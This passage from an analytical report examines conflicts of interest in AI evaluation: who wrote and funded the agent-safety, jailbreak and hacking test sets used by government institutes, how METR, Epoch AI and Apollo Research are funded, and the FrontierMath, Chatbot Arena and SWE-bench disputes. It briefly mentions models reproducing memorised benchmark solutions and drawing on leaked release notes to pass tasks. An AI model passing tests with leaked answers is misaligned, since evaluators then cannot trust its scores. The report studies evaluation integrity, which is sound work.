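Directors owe MLCommons a duty, but a volunteer employed by Microsoft or Meta also owes one to that employer. The argument about long-term incentives may be right, but a company that wants to sell a model this quarter may not think that far ahead. Outside suppliers are a better safeguard because they separate the people who write the prompts from the companies whose models are being tested.

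The best argument for a consortium is probably that competitors watch each other, though MLCommons does not make this argument in its answer. Google's staff would presumably object to a rule that favoured Meta. But this only works where the members' interests differ, and all developers benefit from rules that are easy to satisfy. Under AILuminate's standard, for example, a chatbot may give medical or financial advice as long as it adds a disclaimer, and annotators do not check whether the advice is correct. That rule suits every developer, but it may also be the only practical one, since ordinary annotators cannot verify medical advice. It is impossible to tell from the membership list alone which consideration prevailed.

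Developers outside the consortium have no representative. The public had little say either, because Ghosh and colleagues held no public comment period, as they acknowledge.

Sponsors of AILuminate could also have their systems included in the first published results. MLCommons selected Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest, whether or not they were sponsors. A sponsor could therefore buy a place in the results and the publicity that came with it, but there is no sign that it could influence its grade.

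### The exercise on agents

In the third exercise, the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information drew on eight sources. Seah and colleagues report how many tasks came from each source but don't name employers or funders, so the last column below comes from the test sets' own publications.

| Test set | Fraud | Leaks | Total | Where the authors worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 28 | 4 | 32 | Gray Swan AI and the UK institute |
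| Agent Safety Bench | 6 | 25 | 31 | Tsinghua University |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 25 | 25 | University of Illinois |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 25 | 25 | University of Toronto and Stanford University, among others |
| BrowserART | 18 | 0 | 18 | Scale AI, with academic co-authors |
| AgentDojo | 13 | 0 | 13 | ETH Zurich and the start-up Invariant Labs |
| Kenyan set | 10 | 0 | 10 | Kenya's team in the exercise |
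| HarmBench | 4 | 0 | 4 | Center for AI Safety, several universities and Microsoft |

The columns add up to 158 tasks, but Seah and colleagues give the total as 156 per language. They also write in the BrowserART entry that the tasks came from Agent Safety Bench. This looks like a copying error, because the next sentence describes a test built around websites, which fits BrowserART.

University teams in which no author worked mainly for a company wrote 81 of the 158 tasks, or 51 per cent. Another 67 came from test sets with at least one co-author from a company, but only HarmBench, which supplied four tasks, had a co-author at a large AI developer. In the multilingual exercise, developers and their consortium supplied 93 per cent of the prompts.

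This change seems to reflect which tests were available rather than a policy on conflicts of interest. Seah and colleagues explain that few public tests for agents existed, so they used what they could find and adapted tests written for chatbots. Academic groups had written much of the available material.

The companies in the table have their own interests. Gray Swan AI sells security testing for AI models, and Scale AI sells training data and evaluations to developers. In June 2025, shortly before the Network published the exercise, Meta bought about 49 per cent of Scale AI. Interests can arise after a test is written. BrowserART was finished before Meta's purchase, so a declaration published with it would not have mentioned Meta.

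Authors can also have ties to organizations that don't employ them. Zico Kolter, a co-author of AgentHarm, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. University researchers are not necessarily independent, since companies and philanthropic foundations also fund academic research. The UK institute co-wrote the largest of the eight test sets, which gave it an interest in seeing its own work adopted.

The institutes rewrote many tasks before using them. They changed questions such as "how can I do this" into orders such as "do this for me", often wrote the simulated tools, and set the rules for passing and failing. The original authors therefore had less control over the final test than the counts suggest, and much less than Meta and MLCommons had in the multilingual exercise.

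The cybersecurity part used two academic test sets. Researchers at Stanford wrote Cybench, which has 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and researchers at Princeton wrote InterCode, which supplied 79 tasks. The institutes used a version of Cybench prepared by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though the center is not listed as a participant in the exercise. Percy Liang, the Stanford professor who co-chaired AILuminate's working group, also co-wrote Cybench and SQuAD 2.0, so he contributed to tests used in all three exercises.

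The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia then varied the agents' settings, such as the randomness of their output and the tools they could use. Seah and colleagues found that the choice of benchmark affected success more than any of these settings. One model solved over half of the InterCode tasks with a budget of 125,000 tokens (units of text), while neither model scored much above 5 per cent on Cybench with 150,000. A sponsor who wanted the models to look weak could have chosen Cybench alone, though as far as the record shows, nobody chose it for that reason.

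### The software

The pilot ran on two software toolkits, Moonshot and Inspect. Singapore used Moonshot again for the multilingual exercise and the tests on fraud and leaks. The cybersecurity tests used Inspect's standard format.

Moonshot is a project of the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority set up in 2023. Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the foundation's first leading members. The UK AI Security Institute created and still develops Inspect. Both toolkits are open source, so anyone can check the code for the kind of difference that changed Singapore's mathematics score by six points in the pilot.

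Singapore led the multilingual exercise and provided the software. Its national AI Verify Foundation also helped to develop AILuminate, the main test set, and leads the work on a Chinese version. These roles give Singapore a reason to prefer AILuminate and Moonshot to the alternatives, just as the British institute has a reason to prefer AgentHarm and Inspect. They do not give Singapore a stake in Mistral's or Google's scores.

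### From exposure to evidence of bias

Knowing who wrote a test can reveal a conflict of interest. Google clearly had one in the multilingual exercise through its money, its staff and its model, Gemma 2. The published results cannot show whether this raised Gemma 2's score.

Vij and colleagues did not say which model earned which score, so a reader cannot tell whether Google's model was Model A, which gave acceptable responses 85.1 per cent of the time on average, or Model B, which did so 73.7 per cent of the time. There is also some doubt about which Mistral model they tested, because they describe both models as having 20 to 30 billion parameters, whereas the open version of Mistral Large has 123 billion. Seah and colleagues did not name the models they tested in the part of the third exercise on fraud and leaks, so a reader cannot tell whether any author had an interest in those models.

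In the multilingual exercise, the tests for four of the five harms each came from a single source. Both models did worst on jailbreaking in most languages. That may be because their safeguards were weak, because Meta wrote hard prompts for its competitors' models, or because the institutes merged the instructions into one message. Nobody can separate these explanations without jailbreaking prompts from a second author.

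Only the privacy prompts allow a comparison between authors. If MLCommons' prompts favoured Gemma 2, its lead over Mistral should be larger on MLCommons' 100 privacy prompts than on the 48 Japanese ones. Suppose both models respond acceptably 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. The difference between the two leads then has a standard error of about 10 points in any one language, so only a distortion of roughly 20 points would be distinguishable from chance. Even with the models' names attached, the results could have revealed a large bias but not a moderate one.

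## Surveys of who evaluates AI systems and who pays

AI developers describe a new model and how it performed in a document called a system card. Most of the tests they cite there are their own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, traces 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards to the organisations behind them and to those organisations' funders. It classes 68 per cent of the evaluations as internal, which leaves about 166 from outside, or roughly two per card.

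The same outside evaluators help test models for multiple developers, and in some cases the developers fund them, though the paper's abstract doesn't give the number of evaluators funded this way. Much of the money comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and it is significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce. Random allocation is a weak comparison, because a foundation that worries about AI risk will naturally support several groups that study it. The result shows that many evaluators share funders, but it doesn't establish that the funders influence their findings.

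System cards are limited as evidence because developers write them. Leicht points out that developers can promote convenient findings by choosing what to feature, and the 519 evaluations don't include any that a developer left out. Evaluators and funders also disclose only part of what they do, as the paper acknowledges.

The 68 per cent figure also depends on how "internal" is defined. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) names SecureBio, FutureHouse and Faculty.ai as sources of the biology tests in an Anthropic system card. If Anthropic's staff ran a virology test that SecureBio wrote, the evaluation could count as internal because Anthropic ran it or external because SecureBio wrote it. The abstract does not specify which rule the count follows.

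In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied tests on other topics, such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. They collected 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from outsiders. They scored the detail on each of seven topics from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough to understand the result in context). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

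The real gap between the scores for outside papers and developers' reports is probably smaller than the reported one. The researchers found most of the outside papers by searching for each topic, and they kept mainly peer-reviewed work. For developers, they accepted blog posts and press releases, and gave a zero for every topic a developer did not cover. The developers' average is also hard to reconcile with the breakdown by sector, where industry's release reports average 0.56 and no sector exceeds 0.77. The scores measure how much an evaluator disclosed, so a detailed report of a bad test would score well.

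The same researchers interviewed ten people at organisations that build models. One said of environmental costs that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. These are anonymous opinions from a small group, but unlike a list of funders, they are evidence that commercial interests affect what developers publish. The comments concern missing results, and nobody suggested that a developer had altered a score.

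Reuel and colleagues disclosed that some of them had worked on models or evaluations in their sample. Ghosh, for instance, works at Hugging Face, but this does not seem to have helped the company, which averaged 0.43 and ranked fourth from the bottom of the 16 developers in the main comparison. Their dataset records whether a result came from the model's developer, but the fields they describe do not include who paid for it. They left out reports by the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research because those deal with other dangers, such as biological weapons.

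### What evaluators disclose about themselves

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, did include those three evaluators. They picked 20 reports on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025, and scored each from 0 to 2 for how fully it described nine aspects of the evaluation. One aspect, which they call integrity, covers the selection and payment of the evaluators. The averages look different for the 13 reports by developers and the seven by outside evaluators:

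| Aspect | Developers' reports | Outside evaluators' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.08 | 1.71 |
| Procedures | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| Identity of the evaluators | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Access to the model and resources | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Selection and payment of the evaluators | 0.23 | 0.00 |

Outside evaluators were more open than developers about the limits of their tests, but less open about themselves. Seventeen of the 20 reports contained no information on how evaluators were selected or paid. The other three, from Cohere and Google, each scored 1. Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background, so readers of the other 17 could not check for conflicts of interest.

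Staufer and colleagues scored only disclosure, so a low score does not show that an evaluator was hiding something. A report that openly described a serious conflict would get a 2, while a report that did not mention conflicts would get a 0 even if its evaluator had none. An evaluator may also list its donors on its website and see no need to repeat them in a report. Evaluators had no settled custom to follow either, and 14 of the 25 papers on good practice that Staufer and colleagues reviewed do not mention selection or payment. Practice may have improved since, and METR now promises to disclose any conflict it could not remove in its assessments of companies.

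### Who pays METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI

METR takes no money from AI companies and accepts no compensation from anyone for its risk assessments. But companies let it use their models for free, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) lists the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott among the project's backers. METR's other donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

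METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, by METR's founder, describes a looser and apparently earlier policy, under which METR was open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

Two of METR's supporters, the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, take part in the Network's joint tests. The Institute is a donor, and the Office pays METR for technical assistance. Their support gives METR a reason to please governments, separate from any reason to please developers. The public list of donors is incomplete, since it ends with "many others". METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that the organization's confidentiality rules cover funding and relationships with developers, at levels ranging from public to tightly restricted.

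Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and writes benchmarks, takes money from AI developers. Its *Funders* lists work for OpenAI, which paid for the mathematics test FrontierMath, and for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. In 2025, Epoch tested models for Google DeepMind and xAI. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, and considers whether it will have full editorial independence before accepting a partner. It also holds AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio, which gives it a financial interest in the industry as a whole.

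But Epoch probably depends more on one foundation than on any developer. The donation amounts it has published for the period since 2022 total about 50.1 million dollars, of which 47.8 million came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The list excludes donations under 70,000 dollars, and Epoch does not publish what its clients pay. Even so, Epoch could presumably survive losing xAI as a client, but would have to shrink drastically if Coefficient Giving withdrew.

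Open Philanthropy also funded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception among other things. It recommended $1,535,480 for start-up costs, and its *Apollo Research General Support* records a further $2,178,700. Apollo Research is now becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company committed to a public purpose. It had told its philanthropic funders that this might happen.

A job advertisement, *Apollo Research AI safety evals is hiring across evals*, describes test campaigns every couple of weeks on models from the major developers. It is unclear whether the developers pay for these campaigns, but a company needs customers and they are the obvious ones.

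### Coefficient Giving and Anthropic

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also pays for tests that governments use. It lists the hacking test Cybench, the biology test LAB-Bench and METR's task families among the benchmarks it funded. The British and American institutes used them on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The Network also used Cybench in its third joint exercise.

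A funder's personal ties to AI developers can matter even if it takes no money from them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, according to the newsletter essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The essay is a critical commentary and is careless in places. It gives 336 million dollars as the total for both Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants and its grants to all causes. It reports no evidence that Karnofsky's job has influenced any grant, but argues that no mechanism would prevent this.

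Coefficient Giving has rules on conflicts of interest. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it prohibited staff from trading shares of companies on a restricted list and required them to bring other potential conflicts to its legal team for a decision. Such rules can keep a grant officer with a friend at Anthropic out of a decision, but they would not obviously cover a former leader who now works there, or the loyalty his old colleagues may feel towards him. The foundation has also acknowledged its dominance in a post titled "AI safety and security need more funders".

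According to the same essay, Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021 and is the main funder of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI developers on safety. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first but has lowered its score three times. Either fact is compatible with an honest rating. Epoch lists a gift of $600,000 from Tallinn himself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he backs, has supported Epoch and METR. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) also lists the fund among the main donors to FAR.AI, another safety research group. If Tallinn still owns shares in Anthropic, he has a conflict of interest whenever he pays someone to assess it, though he may well also want to know whether its models are dangerous.

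Reliance on a few donors can be a problem even if none of them has ties to a developer. The essay cites tax filings showing that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. This may only mean that one grant ended before the next began, but a group whose income varies this much has good reason to care what its next donor thinks.

### Dependence on access

METR has avoided developers' money more thoroughly than most evaluators, but it still needs their permission to see unreleased models. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it had no formal commitments of access. Because METR also uses its free access for research, a quarrel with one developer could disrupt much more than a single evaluation. METR might also lose donations, since some donors presumably support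 it because it can see models that others cannot.

There is direct evidence that this dependence has affected METR's work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for strong working relationships with companies influenced how METR designed the pilot. One example was a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company drop out without a public announcement. If companies that expected bad assessments left unnoticed, the remaining companies would make the industry look safer than it is.

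METR also removed some details that supported its main claims, and did not flag every removal in the published text. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response. METR had little to gain by admitting any of this, so its admission is more credible than an outsider's accusation would be. The admission concerns METR's process and does not show that METR softened a conclusion.

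Good relations with developers do not guarantee evaluators full access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most outside evaluators have not had access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard for them to judge whether a company's internal safeguards work. Illinois now requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, but the developers hire the auditors themselves.

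### Independence in different countries

An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still lack the means to test AI systems. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) sets three conditions for independence. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from developers or from whoever supplies their computers and data. They must be able to run and repeat the tests. Their institution must also last long enough to keep testing.

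Adan and colleagues examined 12 evaluation projects concerned with Africa, selected from over 200 candidate sources. They rated only two as highly independent: Sunbird AI in Uganda, which paid for its computing with a foundation grant, and the South African project SAfriSenti, which relied mainly on its institutions' own hardware and on volunteers. They rated Uhura, a benchmark by the African research community Masakhane, as partly independent. Its co-authors tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI, and several of them had ties to a model provider.

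They acknowledge that their ratings follow partly from their definitions. They define independence to include the ability to run tests, so a project that controls its own equipment is bound to score better. They also treat a philanthropic grant as a resource that the evaluator controls, because the donor cannot withdraw it during the funded period. This is reasonable for a single project, but it would miss any pressure on an organisation like Epoch when its main grant comes up for renewal.

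The same researchers coded the roles of all ten members in the Network's three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but the lead institute ran them and supplied the scoring instruments. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no record of running a model in any of the exercises. Canada is a wealthy country, which suggests that a lack of money does not fully explain the difference.

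These arrangements give the lead institute most of the discretion over a test, though none of them is a conflict of interest in itself. In the third exercise, the judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues note that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the scoring, but do not claim that this caused the errors. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada had wanted to run the models.

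## Documented cases from AI benchmarks

Nobody can tell from the results of the joint exercises whether an author's interest affected a score. Three disputes over public AI benchmarks offer more evidence because they made contracts, private tests or detailed audits public. OpenAI paid for the mathematics test FrontierMath, Meta tested many versions of Llama 4 on a popular leaderboard, and OpenAI endorsed and then rejected two programming tests. All three involve capability benchmarks, on which a developer normally wants a high score.

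### FrontierMath and OpenAI

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the unpublished problems in FrontierMath for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI also has the problems and their solutions, apart from a held-out set. It therefore owned a test that the public would use to compare its models with its rivals' models. Epoch AI had an interest too, since it was scoring a client's models, and OpenAI later commissioned harder problems from it.

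Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to name the company, which Epoch AI requested before the announcement but received only in time for the launch of OpenAI's model o3 on 20 December. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, o3 solved 25.2 per cent of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. On the day of the launch, Epoch AI updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could see them.

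Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was paying for their work. The contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI but allowed it to tell them about the sponsorship. In January 2025 a contractor complained publicly, and Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. Meyer (2025) quotes him in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* as saying that OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train its models on the problems. OpenAI had not yet answered Meyer's question about whether it had used its access in training o3.

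Even if OpenAI kept its promise not to train on the problems, it could still run successive versions of a model on them and keep whichever changes raised the score. Its rivals could not do the same, because Epoch AI may not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

The held-out set was meant to settle such doubts, but it was not ready when OpenAI announced its score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's figure but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on that set. The set was to contain 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This is a weaker safeguard than keeping the questions secret, because a company could pay mathematicians to solve them.

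In April 2025 Epoch AI published its own score for o3, which was only about 10 per cent (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). When OpenAI presented o3, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the model had scored over 25 per cent "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing power for each answer. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* describes the 25 per cent as probably an upper bound, from a version with more computing power than the one OpenAI released. This difference in computing power is an ordinary explanation for the gap. It is fair to complain that OpenAI advertised a score its customers could not expect to get, but that is different from saying it cheated with the problems.

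A better check for cheating would compare one model's score on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its score on the 50 whose solutions it lacked. Even this check would miss a moderate effect. If the model's true score is 25 per cent, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 6.7 points, so the score on the 50 problems would have to fall to about 12 per cent to be distinguishable from chance variation. At a true score of 10 per cent, it would have to fall almost to zero.

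The public record establishes that OpenAI had a large conflict of interest and that readers of its announcement did not know the terms of its arrangement with Epoch AI. The critic Gary Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI had deliberately made itself look closer to human-level AI than it was, but the record does not establish that intention, or that OpenAI's access raised o3's score. To its credit, Epoch AI published a score less than half as high as its client's.

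Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information about each benchmark. Ownership of the original problems did not change. In January 2026, Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch AI's scores, still noted that OpenAI had exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. Readers can now take the conflict into account, but disclosure did not give other developers the same access.

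### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that takes the strength of each opponent into account. On the usual scale:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

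On Chatbot Arena, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the votes, and a lead of 10 points about 51 per cent. Even a small lead matters commercially, because the company can still advertise first place. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment depended on the rankings.

Meta entered a specially tuned variant of Llama 4 that differed from the version it released to the public. The score came from genuine votes for that variant, so it did not measure the released version, whatever Meta intended.

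In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how developers used Chatbot Arena before launching their models. They combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. To identify models that companies were testing under false names, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025. Meta had 27 such models on the main leaderboard, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 and academic laboratories had none. A company could test all its variants in private and publish only the best score.

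Eight of the study's 13 authors worked for Cohere, a developer that competes with Meta and Google on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study because the site seemed to show Cohere's model to users less often than rival models. Cohere had a reason to find fault with the leaderboard, but it also had models to experiment with, which an outside critic would have lacked.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies that LMArena had a secret policy and points to the rules for testing unreleased models that LMArena published in March 2024. It also denies that LMArena favoured large companies, saying that anyone could submit variants if there was capacity and that LMArena had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. But in the same reply LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, so the old rules apparently did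 not make that clear. Companies that knew about the option had an advantage over those that did not, even if LMArena would have treated them all equally.

The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing raises a score:

| Who made the estimate | What they compared | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Best of 20 simulated variants with a single simulated variant | About 50 |
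| Singh and colleagues | Two identical copies of a Cohere model on the real site | 17 |
| Singh and colleagues | Two different versions of a larger Cohere model on the real site | 38 |
| LMArena | Best of 50 tests, with 3,000 votes | About 11 |

The simulation is the weakest evidence in this table. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores, and a wider spread automatically produces a larger gain. The preprint also gives two different results, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 variants in another.

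The identical copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so LMArena is right that the 17-point gap is within the noise. But if Meta's 27 variants had been equally good and their scores had the same margin of error, luck alone would have put the top scorer about 22 points above its true level. This gain shrinks as more people vote, which is why LMArena's estimate is lower, and it disappears if voting on the released model continues for long enough.

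The 38-point gap between two different versions is harder to attribute to luck, and here the two sides disagree about what the leaderboard is for. LMArena thinks it is good if private tests help a company find the version that users like best. Singh and colleagues worry that companies find the version that suits Chatbot Arena's voters, which may not be better at anything else. They trained a small model on varying amounts of Chatbot Arena data. When this data made up 70 per cent of the training mix, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not directly apply to its own human votes. Even so, the experiment suggests that access to the prompts can help a model score higher on similar ones, and Singh and colleagues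 estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Chatbot Arena data.

After the study, LMArena promised to mark retired models. It also promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants at the same time, it would label the score "provisional" until it received 2,000 new votes. Meta's 27 variants would probably have triggered that label, while Google's 10 would not. The researchers had asked LMArena to do more, including setting a public limit on private variants (they suggested three at a time) and permanently publishing every score. LMArena did not accept either demand in its reply, and defended its practice of publishing results only for publicly available models.

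### SWE-bench and OpenAI

The programming test SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source projects, together with the project's code. The model writes a fix, and a program runs tests that the model has not seen. The fix counts only if it passes all of them. Researchers released SWE-bench in 2023, and many of its tasks turned out to be unfair because the tests required details missing from the bug report.

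OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a corrected version of SWE-bench, which OpenAI had made with the original authors. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and removed any task in which at least one reviewer saw a serious flaw. Of the remaining tasks, 500 became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, OpenAI's own model, solved 33.2 per cent of these 500, compared with 16 per cent of the original set.

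OpenAI sells models that write code, so it had an interest in high scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its role in the benchmark was public from the first day, unlike its role in FrontierMath, and it published the reviewers' verdicts on every task they had screened. OpenAI also had an interest in lower scores, because it used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, to judge how far its models could act on their own. A higher score there could move a model into a higher risk category.

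GPT-4o's score doubled, and its results rose within each level of difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not simply hard ones. The doubling therefore does not show that OpenAI made the test easy for itself. However, OpenAI reported this comparison only for GPT-4o, so it does not show whether competitors' models gained as much.

Developers had more room to influence their scores when they ran the test themselves. Reiter (2025) reports that an outsider, Alejandro Cuadron, got much lower scores for OpenAI's model o1 than OpenAI had reported. Reiter calls this gaming, though he concedes that OpenAI's changes to the set-up might be justified. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7 to 28.3 per cent depending on the software around the model, so Cuadron's lower scores are weak evidence of manipulation.

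OpenAI also left out 23 of the 500 tasks when it tested GPT-5. A model that solves 75 per cent of the remaining 477 but would have failed all 23 would score about 72 per cent on the full set. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes such omissions as fairly common and usually due to technical problems. Anthropic left out 11 tasks for one of its models. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 and expects this to make almost no difference.

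#### The withdrawal

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the remaining tasks were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent:

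- 35.5 per cent had tests that insisted on one particular way of writing the fix;
- 18.8 per cent had tests for features that the task did not mention;
- 5.1 per cent had other faults.

This amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the full set. If all 82 were impossible to solve honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent. The record at the time was 80.9 per cent, which would leave little room to measure further improvement.

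OpenAI audited only tasks that its own model tended to fail. This method finds tests that are too strict but misses tests so lenient that a wrong answer passes. The figure of 59.4 per cent also does not cover the other 362 tasks, and Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent for the whole set.

The second reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the answers in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the wording for some tasks. OpenAI had warned of contamination in 2024 because the bug reports and fixes were public. It also reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and that in one of them the model's reasoning contained details from the project's release notes.

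OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The test was developed by Scale AI, a company partly owned by OpenAI's competitor Meta. OpenAI had found less contamination in it but had not yet audited its tasks. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the public tasks), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent).

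This time the audit also looked for tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks. The other broken tasks, about a quarter of the set, were mostly too strict, unclear or misleading. Models could still pass some of these, because a model that failed them all could not score much above 75 per cent, and the best score had already reached 80.3 per cent, up from 23.3 per cent eight months earlier. Some models must have guessed the missing requirements or seen the solutions before.

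#### When a competitor retires the test

A company that can persuade others to adopt or drop a test has some power over which comparisons the public sees. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified when a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, held the record at 80.9 per cent, according to Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* points out that OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol. A suspicious reader could see a motive in the timing of either decision.

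The technical grounds are sound even if one doesn't trust OpenAI's motives. Anyone can read the example tasks and see that a test requires a function name that the bug report never mentions. OpenAI's evidence of contamination implicates its own models as well as its competitors', and it could have avoided the embarrassment of its reversal on SWE-bench Pro by staying silent. Epoch AI now also rates SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed".

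The remaining concern is OpenAI's choice of which test to audit and when. A developer has more reason to look for faults in a test on which it is losing, even if every fault it finds is real. OpenAI also suggested that the field move towards privately written tests, such as its own GDPval. These tests leak less easily into training data, but their owner has more control over the tasks than it had over public bug reports.

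Few other organisations could have paid for these audits. Outsiders have mostly rerun the tests, which costs less. In February 2026 SWE-bench's own team tested the current models afresh. Willison (2026) welcomed this in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* because the laboratories had not supplied the scores. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reproduced the figures that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. That is evidence that OpenAI reported its score honestly, but not that the tasks were sound.

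### How such cases come to light

Each of these cases became public because someone had a reason and the means to investigate. A contractor objected to the secrecy around FrontierMath, a company with competing models investigated Chatbot Arena, and OpenAI audited tests it had recommended. Benchmarks sponsored by a company with a stake in the results rarely make news if the sponsorship had no ill effect, or if nobody outside the company could see the effect. These three cases are therefore not enough to estimate how often conflicts of interest distort tests, though Chatbot Arena does show that companies test many variants in private when allowed to.

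It is also uncertain how far these cases apply to safety tests. Private testing works the same way for benchmarks and safety tests, but the developer's incentive to find errors can differ. A faulty programming task that rejects correct answers lowers the model's score, so the developer has a reason to find and report it. The same fault in a test of dangerous hacking skills makes the model look less dangerous, so a developer that wants to release the model has little reason to look for it.

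## Experiments and reviews from other industries

The disputes over FrontierMath, Chatbot Arena and SWE-bench don't show how the same people would have behaved without a conflict of interest. Researchers studying other industries have come closer to showing this, because they could compare hundreds of audits or thousands of drug trials. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on factories in western India.

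### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

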